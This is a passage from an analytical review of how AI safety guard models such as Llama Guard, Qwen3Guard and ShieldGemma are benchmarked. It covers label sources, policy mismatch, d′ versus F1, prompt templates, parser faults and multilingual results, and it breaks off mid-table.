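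Guards often vary this much between categories, and *Poly-Guard* also reports wide variation. It finds that newer versions within a series cover more risks but sometimes do worse on the common ones. Comparing an old 7B Llama Guard with a new 12B one therefore partly means comparing two sets of rules.

### How the items got their labels

More than 99% of the items come from two older datasets. BeaverTails supplied 11,553 items, all unsafe. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web, supplied 67,521, including all 35,938 safe items in the benchmark. The remaining 257 are harmful requests from HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

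Harsh and colleagues labelled the web fragments using scores from the Perspective API, an automated service that rates text for kinds of toxicity such as insults and threats, so no person decided whether a fragment was safe. Each fragment in RealToxicityPrompts has a prompt and a continuation. The researchers averaged the scores of the two parts for each of seven kinds of toxicity and labelled the fragment unsafe if the highest average exceeded 0.5.

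But they write that they evaluated only prompts. If the guards didn't receive the continuations, some labels depend partly on text that the guards never read. BeaverTails has a similar problem. Its annotators judged each question together with its answer, as Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) explain in *CourtGuard*. A harmless question with a harmful answer would count as unsafe, and a guard that read only the question would be right to pass it.

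Different categories also tend to come from different sources. Most of the violent items are probably chatbot questions from BeaverTails, while the profanity comes mainly from the web. Llama Guard 4 catches over 92% of the items from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, 63% of those from BeaverTails and 22% of those from RealToxicityPrompts. It may therefore miss profanity partly because much of it is in web fragments that contain no request to a chatbot.

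The 0.5 cut-off is itself a safety rule. At a cut-off of 0.3, 60,042 of the web fragments count as unsafe, but at 0.7 only 7,562 do, so the label changes for 78% of all the web fragments. Harsh and colleagues consider their conclusions robust because Qwen3Guard 4B has the highest recall at every cut-off they tried.

The ranking by F1 is much less stable. At 0.5, Qwen3Guard 4B has the second-highest F1 of the 14, at 75.6, and Llama Guard 4 is twelfth, at 46.8. At 0.7, Qwen3Guard 4B drops to tenth, at 49.4, and Llama Guard 4 is ninth, at 51.3. Much of this comes from the base rate, which falls from 54.7% to 24.4%, so false alarms lower F1 more for a guard that flags freely.

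Combining datasets adds another source of error, because they may define a category such as "violence" differently. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged nine safety datasets and concluded that mapping the old labels directly onto shared categories would introduce mismatch and noise, so it relabelled the whole collection. In the first phase, it had three language models judge each item and accepted a label only if all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories.

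### The middle label and the policy prompt

Qwen3Guard 4B ranks first when its middle label, "controversial", is counted as unsafe, as Harsh and colleagues did. When they counted it as safe instead, recall fell from 84.0% to 46.8%, and the guard dropped to tenth place. Its false-positive rate, the share of safe items it flags, also fell, from 46.0% to 6.9% (calculated from recall and precision).

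gpt-oss-safeguard judges content by whatever policy the operator supplies, so its results depend on that policy. Harsh and colleagues state that they used "NIST category-specific policy prompts", named after a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But they defined the eight categories themselves. They also don't print the prompts, so readers can't check whether the policy told the model to flag an insult in web text.

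Results from another paper suggest that the prompts mattered. *YuFeng-XGuard* gave gpt-oss-safeguard the rules Alibaba had used to label its own training data, which include a category for abusive curses. The model then scored 74.2 on the prompts of RTP-LX, a multilingual relative of RealToxicityPrompts, while Llama Guard 4 scored 44.3.

StrongREJECT allows a closer check because both teams used it, though Harsh and colleagues kept only 154 of its 313 prompts. Each cell gives an F1 score.

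| Guard | Harsh and colleagues | *YuFeng-XGuard* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 96.3 | 95.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 90.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | 70.6 | 99.8 |

Llama Guard 4 scores nearly the same in both teams' tests, while gpt-oss-safeguard does much better with Alibaba's rules. More strangely, Harsh and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard missed 70 of the 154 prompts, though it led their overall ranking and caught almost everything in Alibaba's test. Different rules can't explain that gap, since the guard's policy is the same in both tests. A fault in the template or the parser is more likely, and it could have affected other results in the study.

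Suleymanov and colleagues tested gpt-oss-safeguard on chatbot replies to jailbreaks. Three people labelled the replies according to MLCommons rules, and the guard's prompt was written to match those rules. It caught 90.1% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the safe ones. In the study by Harsh and colleagues, the same model caught 24.9% of unsafe items and flagged 7.2% of safe ones. The two studies used very different material, so matching rules can't explain the whole difference, but the model can clearly achieve high recall at a low false-positive rate.

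The same researchers also changed the rules while keeping the model the same. Their own system, CourtGuard, has language models debate a reply using the relevant policy documents. When they added OpenAI's usage policies to the MLCommons rules, accuracy with a 20B model rose from 84.0% to 88.7% on JailJudge and from 80.0% to 85.2% on HarmBench. Gaps between neighbouring sizes in a guard series are usually smaller than these gains.

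### Why mismatch lowers d′

Changing a guard's threshold leaves d′ roughly the same, as with Nvidia's strict and permissive Aegis guards, but a mismatch between the guard's policy and the benchmark's lowers it. A guard that catches 90% of the content covered by its own policy and flags 5% of everything else would have a d′ of 2.9 on a benchmark with the same policy.

Now suppose that 40% of the benchmark's unsafe items fall outside the guard's policy. The guard treats them like safe text and flags 5% of them, so its recall is

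0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56

The false-positive rate is still 5%, and d′ falls to 1.8. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because to reach 90% recall the guard would have to flag about 75% of the items outside its policy, and so about 75% of the safe items.

In the 14-guard test, Llama Guard 4 has a d′ of about 0.8, compared with 1.1 for Qwen3Guard 4B in strict mode and 1.4 in loose mode (calculated from recall and precision). The recall, precision and accuracy in the paper's tables all fit a false-positive rate of 11.0% for Llama Guard 4, so the paper's chart of confusion matrices, which implies a rate of 27% and a d′ of 0.2, is probably wrong.

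Even at 0.8, a permissive threshold can't fully explain the low recall. ShieldGemma 2B flags about as many safe items as Llama Guard 4, 11.9%, but catches 45.5% of the unsafe ones. Qwen3Guard 4B in loose mode and gpt-oss-safeguard both flag about 7% of safe items, but Qwen3Guard catches nearly twice as many unsafe ones.

The paper's AUC column doesn't help separate a guard's threshold from its ability. Each guard's AUC equals the average of its recall and the share of safe items it passed, so Harsh and colleagues evidently calculated it from the final verdicts instead of the underlying scores.

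A low d′ can mean that the guard follows different rules from the benchmark or that it applies its rules poorly. Results by category help distinguish these explanations. Measured against the same safe items, Llama Guard 4 has a d′ of about 2.1 on violence and close to zero on profanity. A generally weak guard probably wouldn't show such a gap, though the difference between the sources probably widens it. Llama Guard 4 has a d′ of about 1.8 on the jailbreak replies that Suleymanov and colleagues' annotators labelled under MLCommons rules, which are close to Meta's.

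### Qwen3Guard under two sets of rules

Qwen3Guard's two modes show the effect of mismatch more clearly because both use the same model. The table gives F1 scores on English prompts, as reported in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The last three columns come from the Qwen team's ablation of the middle label on a 4B guard, before the team cleaned the labels. The averages in those columns and the 8B's loose-mode average are calculated from the published table.

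| Test | 8B, strict | 8B, loose | 4B, no middle label | 4B, strict | 4B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
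| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Switching the 8B model from strict to loose mode raises its score by 13.9 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15.4 on Aegis. On average, the two modes score almost the same.

The 4B guard trained with the middle label averaged 85.6 in one mode and 85.1 in the other, both slightly below the 85.8 of the guard trained without it. The average rises to 89.4 only when the better mode is chosen for each test, so the benefit comes entirely from matching the guard's rule to the benchmark's.

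Part of the swing comes from base rates, because strictness costs more on a test with few unsafe items. But the published scores show that the rules differ as well. The formula from the threshold section, R = F(1 + f)/(2 − F), limits how many of the 8B's "controversial" prompts each benchmark can have labelled unsafe:

1. On Aegis, strict mode scores 0.914. Recall can't exceed 1, so strict mode produces at most 0.19 false alarms per unsafe prompt.
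2. Combining this with the loose-mode score of 0.760 shows that at least 67% of the "controversial" prompts on Aegis have an unsafe label.
3. The same steps for OpenAI Moderation give a maximum of 26%.

These shares still depend on the proportion of safe and unsafe prompts in each set. After correcting for that with the item counts from the first section, the 8B gives the middle label to unsafe prompts at least 1.1 times as often as to safe ones on Aegis, but at most 0.8 times as often on OpenAI Moderation. Qwen3Guard's middle label is therefore more typical of unsafe prompts in Aegis and of safe prompts in OpenAI Moderation, so a single threshold can't suit both.

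Guards without a middle label can also follow different rules from a benchmark, but they have no label that can be counted as either safe or unsafe to match it. WildGuard 7B scores 20 points higher than ShieldGemma 27B on Aegis but 8 points lower on OpenAI Moderation.

### Two ways to judge a prompt

The Qwen team found that benchmarks disagree more about prompts than about replies, and suggests that their creators had two attitudes to risk. Under a "trust-but-verify" approach, a borderline prompt may pass because the chatbot will probably answer it safely. Under a "prevent-at-source" approach, the guard should stop the prompt before it reaches the chatbot, even if the answer might have been harmless.

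If a user asks how people pick locks, a chatbot could explain the hobby or help with a burglary. A guard can label the question safe and rely on a check of the reply to catch any problem, or it can use strict mode and label the question unsafe. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first makes sense only if something checks the reply, so an operator who runs a guard only on prompts has more reason to choose strict mode.

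Judging a reply takes less guesswork because the chatbot has already either helped or not. The 8B model's scores fit this explanation. Changing the mode moves its F1 by up to 15.4 points on prompts. On replies, F1 moves by 6.3 points on SafeRLHF and by no more than 1.6 on the other six tests.

The team offers this as a hypothesis and didn't ask the benchmarks' creators about it. Part of the difference may come from Qwen3Guard itself, which might use the middle label less often for replies.

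### Wrong labels and different standards

Some benchmark labels are plain mistakes, and others correctly apply a rule that the guard's developer doesn't share. The two are hard to tell apart because whoever checks the labels needs a set of rules too.

*YuFeng-XGuard* reports this in training data combined from many public sources. When language models relabelled everything under one taxonomy, some items flipped from safe to unsafe or the other way round. The paper estimates that about 10% of the data was inconsistent, and some of those samples were removed. It attributes the flips to the sources' differing standards, so the 10% is not an error rate. The figure also comes from training data, so it is not direct evidence about the test sets.

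Suleymanov and colleagues audited samples of BeaverTails and ToxicChat by reviewing cases in which CourtGuard disagreed with the benchmark. They changed a label only if three people all agreed with CourtGuard, which changed 14.7% of the labels in the BeaverTails sample and 14.4% in the ToxicChat sample. They stress that a change doesn't mean the original label was wrong. For example, some ToxicChat items had a toxic prompt and an empty reply. The original label described the prompt, while the auditors labeled the item safe because an empty reply can't help anyone do harm.

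*HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent failures and judged 51.5% of them to be labelling mistakes. The share was 77% among the harmful prompts that the guard had supposedly missed, but only 3% among its false alarms. The benchmarks had labelled requests for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" and for a joke about men as harmful. Few people would want a guard to block either request, so at least some of these corrections seem right.

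Both audits inflate the corrected scores because they examined only items on which the developer's own system disagreed with the label. They missed items that the system and the benchmark both got wrong, so a correction could only help the system. CourtGuard's F1 on ToxicChat rose from 58 to 78 after the audit, while WildGuard's rose from 53 to 66, which widened CourtGuard's lead from 5 points to 12. HaloGuard's developers also judged the disputed labels by their own guard's policy.

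Label errors affect size comparisons in different ways, depending on whether they are random. If a share e of the labels in a two-label test is wrong at random, a guard with true accuracy a appears to have

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, guards with true accuracies of 95% and 90% would score 86% and 82%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, but the better guard still leads, apart from sampling noise. Random errors can hide a larger guard's advantage, but they don't systematically reverse it.

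Consistent labeling errors can make a more accurate guard score lower than a less accurate one. If annotators consistently label crude jokes as harmful, a guard that has learned to recognize harmless jokes will score lower on them than one that reacts to crude words. Guards in a size series normally share a policy, so a mismatch with the benchmark should affect them about equally. But if the larger guard has learned that policy more accurately, it will lose more points wherever the benchmark departs from the policy.

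HaloGuard's audit provides slight evidence of this. The 4B guard's F1 was 1.2 points higher than the 0.8B's before the label corrections and 0.6 points higher afterwards, so the original labels had not hidden an advantage for the larger model, at least by the developers' own rules.

### Should a good guard catch it anyway?

An operator might reply that this difference in rules doesn't matter, because a good guard should catch harmful content whatever categories its developer listed. Harsh and colleagues similarly argue that missing harmful content is a greater risk than flagging safe content, so they rank guards by recall. This is a fair point for someone choosing a guard to use as it comes. If the operator needs to block harassment, Llama Guard 4's 18.6% recall is a problem even though Meta never listed that category.

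The reply is weaker where the content may not be harmful in the guard's setting. HaloGuard's developers left RTP-LX out of their tests because they built their guard to detect harmful requests, and an insult aimed at a chatbot isn't a request. A customer who swears about a late parcel probably needs an answer more than a block. This argument also suits the developers, since it excuses their guard from a test it would do badly on. Still, Qwen3Guard's output supports the distinction. The 4B model labels about 44% of the unsafe items it flags in the 14-guard test "controversial", meaning that whether they are harmful depends on the context.

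In strict mode, Qwen3Guard 4B reaches 84.0% recall but also flags 46.0% of the items labeled safe. Some of those may be offensive texts that Perspective scored just below the cut-off, so the true rate of needless blocking may be lower. An operator who ranks guards by recall alone would not see how many safe items each one flags.

The profanity results are weak evidence that larger guards are less able. EthicalEye, with 0.27B parameters, catches 92.3% of the profanity, the highest figure in the test, but it also flags about 36% of safe items and catches only 18.6% of violent ones. Detecting swear words evidently doesn't take a large model, and Llama Guard 4 leaves most of them unflagged because Meta built it for other harms. An operator who wants both kinds of protection could run a small toxicity filter beside the guard.

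The objection is strongest for harms on a guard's own list. Llama Guard 4 catches under a third of the items labelled as hate speech or sexual content, and differing definitions may explain only part of that. The 36.5% recall of gpt-oss-safeguard on violence is even harder to explain by different definitions, because almost any safety policy would cover violence. The model is unlikely to be generally incapable, given its results with other policies, but without the wording of the prompts, no one can tell whether it misapplied its instructions or followed bad ones.

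## Can the prompt format change which model wins?

For some guards, the prompt format can change which model wins. In Young's test, changing the template moved ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy between 48.6% and 69.3%, a range of 20.7 points. The gap between ShieldGemma 2B and 9B in the main results is only 7.7 points. But Young didn't vary the template for two sizes of any guard, so the experiment can't show whether the study's size reversals would hold with a different template.

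### Three guards, three answer formats

Developers train a guard to expect a particular template, and the best-known families use quite different ones.

| | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the template | Full list of harm categories | One guideline in Google's example | Full policy and list of categories |
| Answer that flags an item | "unsafe", then a category code | "Yes" | "Unsafe" (or "controversial" in strict mode), with a category |
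| Change when judging a reply | Reworded instruction | Reworded guideline | Extra line stating whether the reply is a refusal |

Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma gives four guidelines, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. Each has one version for prompts, which covers anything a user's message contains or requests, and another for replies, which covers only what the chatbot generates.

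A tester's setup mistakes can make ShieldGemma look less accurate than it is. If the tester supplies only the guideline on dangerous content, ShieldGemma will miss harassment. If the tester replaces Google's question with "Is this prompt safe?" but keeps the old parser, the parser will record a correct "Yes" as a false alarm.

ShieldGemma's verdict is also easy to misread. Google intends testers to use the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If a tester has the model generate text instead, the output is a verdict followed by an explanation, because the template also calls for step-by-step reasoning. The parser must then read only the first word. Searching the whole answer for keywords is risky because "unsafe" contains "safe" and the explanation may well use both words.

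### What happens to answers the parser can't read

A hypothetical guard catches 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, on a test with equal numbers of each. If the parser can't read a fifth of the guard's answers, spread evenly over both kinds of item, its scores depend on how the tester handles those answers.

| Rule for unreadable answers | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | d′ |
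|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| Count them as safe | 72% | 8% | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Count them as unsafe | 92% | 28% | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| Count them as wrong | 72% | 28% | 0.72 | 1.2 |

Every rule except the first lowers d′ as well as F1. So although d′ helps separate ability from strictness, a low d′ can come from either poor judgement or poor formatting. If the larger of two guards breaks the format more often, the result can look like a size reversal.

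Young's parser used a series of rules to find "Yes" or "No", tagged scores, safety labels or telltale keywords. In the template test, it couldn't read 13% to 21% of the outputs from Nemotron 8B, an Nvidia guard. Nemotron's accuracy averaged 58% over the seven templates. If all the unreadable outputs counted as errors, Nemotron was right about 67% to 73% of the time when its verdict was readable (calculated from the published figures).

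Young's main results probably count unreadable answers as errors. On a collection of real jailbreaks, all of them harmful, the ten guards had an average error rate of 56.9% but let through only 45.9% of the prompts. Unreadable answers probably account for the other 11 points. Two of the ten guards also sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it.

### Five guards, seven templates

For the template test, Young ran five guards on all 1,445 prompts with each of seven templates. Six followed the styles of existing guards, including PromptGuard (Meta's jailbreak detector), and the seventh was minimal and generic. The table gives accuracy in percent, with each guard's own template in bold.

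| Template | Qwen3Guard 8B | Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B | Nemotron 8B | ShieldGemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 86.7 | 81.8 | **60.2** | 58.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | **85.8** | 82.0 | 59.7 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 86.8 | 82.3 | 62.4 | 54.3 | **63.2** |
| Granite Guardian | 86.2 | **81.1** | 61.2 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron | 86.0 | 81.5 | 59.1 | **60.4** | 65.5 |
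| PromptGuard | 86.5 | 81.3 | 59.1 | 56.1 | 69.3 |
| Generic | 85.9 | 81.8 | 59.3 | 58.2 | 48.6 |
| Range | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 20.7 |

Qwen3Guard comes first and Granite Guardian second with every template, but the order of the other three guards changes. ShieldGemma 2B is third with four of the templates, fourth with one and last with two. So the template can change which of two weaker guards scores higher, but both always trail the top two by roughly 12 points or more.

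The ranges for the top two guards are hardly larger than the noise. When the five guards use their own templates, their scores differ from those in Young's main results by 0.1 to 0.8 points, probably because Young sampled the models' answers at random, though at a low temperature. A range of 1.0 point across seven templates could be mostly the same kind of variation.

Young takes this stability as a sign that the better guards understand harm instead of relying on the structure of the prompt. That may be true, but the stability could also come from how the guards were run. Some guards come with software that wraps its own instructions around any text it receives. If Young's setup left that wrapping in place, Qwen3Guard would have received its usual template every time, with some extra text. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. Either way, stability isn't evidence of ability, since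 a program that flagged everything would have a range of zero. Llama Guard 3 1B is also fairly stable, and it scores below the 64.7% that such a program would get.

At least part of ShieldGemma 2B's swing in accuracy must come from a change in how readily it flags prompts. Young gives only accuracy for this test, but limits on recall can be calculated from the published accuracies and the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. With the PromptGuard template, the model must have caught at least 53% of the harmful prompts. With the generic template, it caught at most 45%, provided its answers were readable and it did no worse than chance. The PromptGuard template may also have changed the policy the model was applying. Most of the harmful prompts are jailbreaks, which none of Google's four guidelines mentions, but a template written for a jailbreak detector may well mention them.

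Young left ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B out of the template test to avoid repeating model families, so the test lacks the larger model from each reversal. ShieldGemma 9B scored 54.7% in the main results. The 2B would beat that by 14.6 points with its best template and lose by 6.1 with its worst, so this reversal could depend on the template. The Llama Guard reversal looks safer, because the 1B model never falls below 59.1% and the 8B scored 48.4%. The 8B would have to gain almost 11 points from a new template to match the 1B's lowest score, and only testing it could rule that out.

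### Rewording the instructions and rewording the item

Changing a whole template alters the policy, layout and answer format together. Hu (2026) tested smaller changes in *Safety-Flag*. Hu asked four general-purpose models with no guard training to choose option A to flag an item or option B to pass it, then either reworded the instructions or swapped the two letters. The table shows average percentage accuracy on three benchmarks, calculated from the published error rates with harmful and harmless items weighted equally.

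| Model | Original | Reworded | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80 | 78 | 83 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76 | 81 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 64 | 76 |

Swapping the answer letters for "safe" and "unsafe" raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 24 points. The model wrongly flagged 97% of the safe prompts in XSTest with the original letters, but only 33% after the swap. Much of this over-flagging apparently came from a tendency to answer "A" rather than from caution. Rewording the prompt also put OLMo ahead of Qwen2.5, which had originally scored higher.

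In Hu's experiment, rewording preserved the direction of error (too many false alarms or too many misses) in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, while swapping the letters reversed it in four. But the error rates can change a lot even when the direction doesn't. Llama 3.1 8B over-flagged XSTest at 97% before the rewording and 49% after it. Hu didn't repeat the experiment with guards. Guard training might reduce this kind of bias, since the model practises one answer format, or it might make the model more dependent on that format.

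In a similar experiment, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one language model 12 versions of its instructions for judging chatbots' replies. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The average range across the six chatbots tested was 13.4 percentage points, and rewording the instructions without changing their structure could produce a range of 10.8 points.

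Rewording the item under judgement seems to matter less than changing the template. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* rewrote the user's request in several English styles, some with typos, without changing the guards' own instructions. The ranking of the guards barely changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.96 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. General-purpose models used as guards changed their verdicts at most 1.4 points more often than in a control condition. Some small guards did become stricter or more permissive. A polite, wordy style lowered one 4B model's false-positive rate by 4.8 points and raised a 9B model's by 3.0.

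In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) checked sensitivity to wording at two model sizes, which few other teams have done. They paraphrased chatbot replies and counted how often at least one paraphrase reversed a guard's verdict. They used the guard's score to sort the original replies into confidently safe, ambiguous and confidently unsafe, then averaged the reversal rates of the three groups. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, and all figures are percentages.

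| Pair | Reversal rate, larger / smaller | Accuracy, larger / smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, 1B | 44.5 / 50.9 | 72.5 / 68.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, 2B | 27.9 / 28.4 | 80.8 / 79.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, 2B | 29.8 / 35.0 | 47.7 / 48.0 |

On average, the larger guard reversed its verdicts less often in all three pairs, but these averages exaggerate how often verdicts change. For replies that a guard rated confidently safe, the reversal rate was below 1% in every case. The high averages come from the other two groups, which may be very small, since several of their rates are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%. The larger model had the lower reversal rate in six of the nine separate comparisons, which is only weak evidence that size makes a guard less sensitive to changes in wording.

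### ShieldGemma flags too little, except when it flags too much

In most tests, ShieldGemma 9B misses a lot and raises few false alarms. Wu and colleagues found the opposite in TRACE.

| Test of ShieldGemma 9B | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Policy text | How the tester read the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 32 | 4 | Not printed | Rules applied to generated text |
| Kang and colleagues, Instagram | 28 | 5 | Tutorial defaults, not printed | Final verdict |
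| Hu, six benchmarks | 50 | 4 | Guard's native interface | Native verdict |
| Pinneri and Louizos, BeaverTails | 35 or less | – | Not stated | Probability, cut-off 0.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, prompts | Over 60 | Over 52 | Not stated | Up to 1,024 generated tokens |

The limits in the last two rows are calculated from published scores. The BeaverTails calculation assumes that the guard did no worse than chance and uses the item counts from the first section. *Poly-Guard* also fits the permissive pattern, as the 9B model's recall ranges from 1% in finance to 52% in cybersecurity.

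A lower threshold could explain why ShieldGemma flagged more in TRACE, but not why the 2B model did so badly. Wu and colleagues report that the ShieldGemma models had much higher recall than precision. F1 always lies between the two, so the 2B model's precision on prompts must be below its F1 of 49.4%. Since 57% of the prompts are unsafe, a guard that flagged at random would have a precision of 57%. The 2B model therefore flagged a larger share of the safe prompts than of the unsafe ones. The 9B model's precision must likewise be below its F1 of 60.5%, so at best it did slightly better than chance.

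A working guard shouldn't do worse than chance on ordinary safety prompts, and ShieldGemma 2B scored above chance in Young's test, with a d′ of 1.45. A template or parser fault is the most likely explanation for the below-chance result. Wu and colleagues don't print the template they used for ShieldGemma or say how they extracted its verdicts. If their parser treated unreadable answers as unsafe, for instance, the model would seem to flag too many prompts. That would also explain why the 2B and 9B models got identical scores on encrypted text, which could easily make both produce unreadable answers.

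The policy text may have contributed. Google warns that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to how the user describes the safety principles. TRACE has nine risk categories, including data privacy and bad financial advice, and the paper doesn't specify whether ShieldGemma received those categories or Google's four guidelines. If it received only Google's guidelines, it would probably have missed many harms they don't cover. Hu explains ShieldGemma's many misses on BeaverTails the same way.

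The number of questions also affects the false-positive rate. Suppose ShieldGemma wrongly answers "Yes" to 5% of safe items for any one guideline, and its errors are independent. If a tester asks about four guidelines separately and flags an item after any "Yes", the false-positive rate rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With nine guidelines it would be 37%. Real errors overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but two testers could still get quite different false-positive rates from the same weights.

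### The dip in the Qwen3 series

In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) asked ordinary Qwen3 models to judge whether a web agent, an AI system that operates websites, had broken a written rule such as a ban on submitting incomplete forms. The 4B model beat two larger ones, with an average accuracy of 0.80 against 0.61 for the 8B and 0.72 for the 30B, but the 235B scored highest at 0.87.

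Those averages come from a side experiment in which the models received only the first one to five actions of each task. In the main test they received the whole record, and F1 rose steadily with model size. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1, given that about 42% of the test cases are violations.

| Model | Accuracy, first actions only | Accuracy, full record | F1, full record | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ |
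|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 42% | 11% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 76% | 44% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 92% | 61% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 88% | 11% | 2.4 |

Qwen3 8B and 30B are much stricter than Qwen3 4B, and strictness lowers the score when a record stops after one action, because few agents have broken a rule by then. Llama 3.2 3B, which catches under a fifth of the violations in full records, scores 0.91 on these one-action records. Qwen3 4B scores 0.88, the 30B 0.72 and the 8B 0.61.

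Strictness doesn't explain the whole dip. A strict model should have less of a disadvantage with five actions, because more violations have occurred by then, but the 8B model's accuracy falls to 0.49 while the 30B model's reaches 0.75.

The four models differ in more than size. Wen and colleagues list the 8B model as pretrained and the others as instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, which could affect how reliably each model answers in the required form. The 30B model uses only about 3B of its parameters for each token, fewer than the 4B model uses.

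Reasoning mode is another possible cause. Qwen3 8B can write out its reasoning before it answers, but this is optional. Wen and colleagues state that they switched reasoning off for DeepSeek V3.1, but they don't give the setting for Qwen3 8B. The model took 116 milliseconds per case, compared with 85 for Llama 3.1 8B, which leaves little time for long reasoning. It could still have started reasoning and reached its output limit before giving a verdict. The paper doesn't say whether any answers were unreadable, so neither answer format nor reasoning mode can be confirmed as the cause.

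The guard models in the same test show stronger signs of a format problem. A program that flagged every case would have an accuracy of 0.424 and an F1 of 0.595, and Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4 both score within 0.001 of those figures. Llama Guard 2 has an F1 of 0.002, so it flagged almost nothing. Yet Wen and colleagues write that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often label clear violations "safe", which can't be true of guards that flag nearly everything. The two allowed answers were "violation" and "no_violation", so a parser that searched only for "violation" would have found it in both. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but reading a few dozen raw outputs would show whether it did.

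## Where does a small guard reach a real limit?

Small guards have a disadvantage in less common languages, and probably also when they apply difficult rules they didn't learn in training. Guards of every size do badly on other unfamiliar tasks, such as judging records of what AI agents did, until someone trains them for the task. There is only weak published evidence that being larger makes guards worse.

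### Languages

The table shows the F1 scores that the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives for Qwen3Guard in strict mode on RTP-LX prompts. The second column is each language's share of the guard's training data, and the last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Language | Training share (%) | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | Gain, 0.6B to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 1.9 |
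| French | 3.0 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Spanish | 2.7 | 85.3 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 4.8 | 87.1 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 4.2 |
| Chinese | 26.6 | 85.2 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 5.4 |
| Italian | 2.7 | 82.5 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 5.5 |
| Russian | 5.4 | 85.7 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 6.2 |
| Indonesian | 5.4 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 7.1 |
| Korean | 9.9 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 9.1 |
| Arabic | 4.7 | 75.7 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 12.7 |
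| 30 other languages | – | 72.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 11.7 |

The 8B model leads the 0.6B by about two points in English and by almost 12 in the 30 less-covered languages. Going from 4B to 8B adds almost nothing on most English tests but adds four points in those languages. ShieldGemma shows the same pattern, with the 27B model beating the 9B by 0.3 points in English and by 6.6 in the less-covered languages.

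These gains probably arise because the larger base model already knew these languages better before it was trained as a guard. The amount of guard training data in each language doesn't explain them. Korean has more than three times as much as French, but the 8B model's lead is much larger in Korean.

Size can't make up for a language missing from the training data, though. WildGuard 7B, trained on English data, scores 93.9 on the English prompts and 37.5 on the 30 other languages. Qwen3Guard 0.6B, with less than a tenth of the parameters, scores almost twice as high on those languages.

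The advantage of size is less clear on replies. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports RTP-LX reply scores for the three Qwen3Guard models, and the smallest model scores highest in strict mode (79.9, against 79.6 for the middle model and 78.9 for the largest) but lowest in loose mode (82.6, against 86.8 and 87.1).

The threshold could also explain part of the gap on prompts. If most of the prompts are harmful, a larger model that flags more text in Arabic or Korean would get a higher F1 without understanding the language any better. The tables give only F1 for each language, which isn't enough to rule this out.

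### Rules supplied at run time

An online shop might want its guard to enforce a new rule immediately, such as a ban on listings that infringe intellectual property. A guard that learned a fixed set of harm categories can't do this unless it can also read and apply new rules.

The YuFeng-XGuard team built two tests of this ability. The e-commerce test adds new rules, and the scope test widens or narrows existing harm categories. The team ran two guards and two ordinary Qwen3 models, the latter with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Each cell gives recall, precision and F1. The d′ columns are calculated from the published figures, assuming half the items are unsafe.

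| Model | E-commerce test | d′ | Scope test | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 0.32 / 0.99 / 0.49 | 2.3 | 0.04 / 0.50 / 0.07 | 0 |
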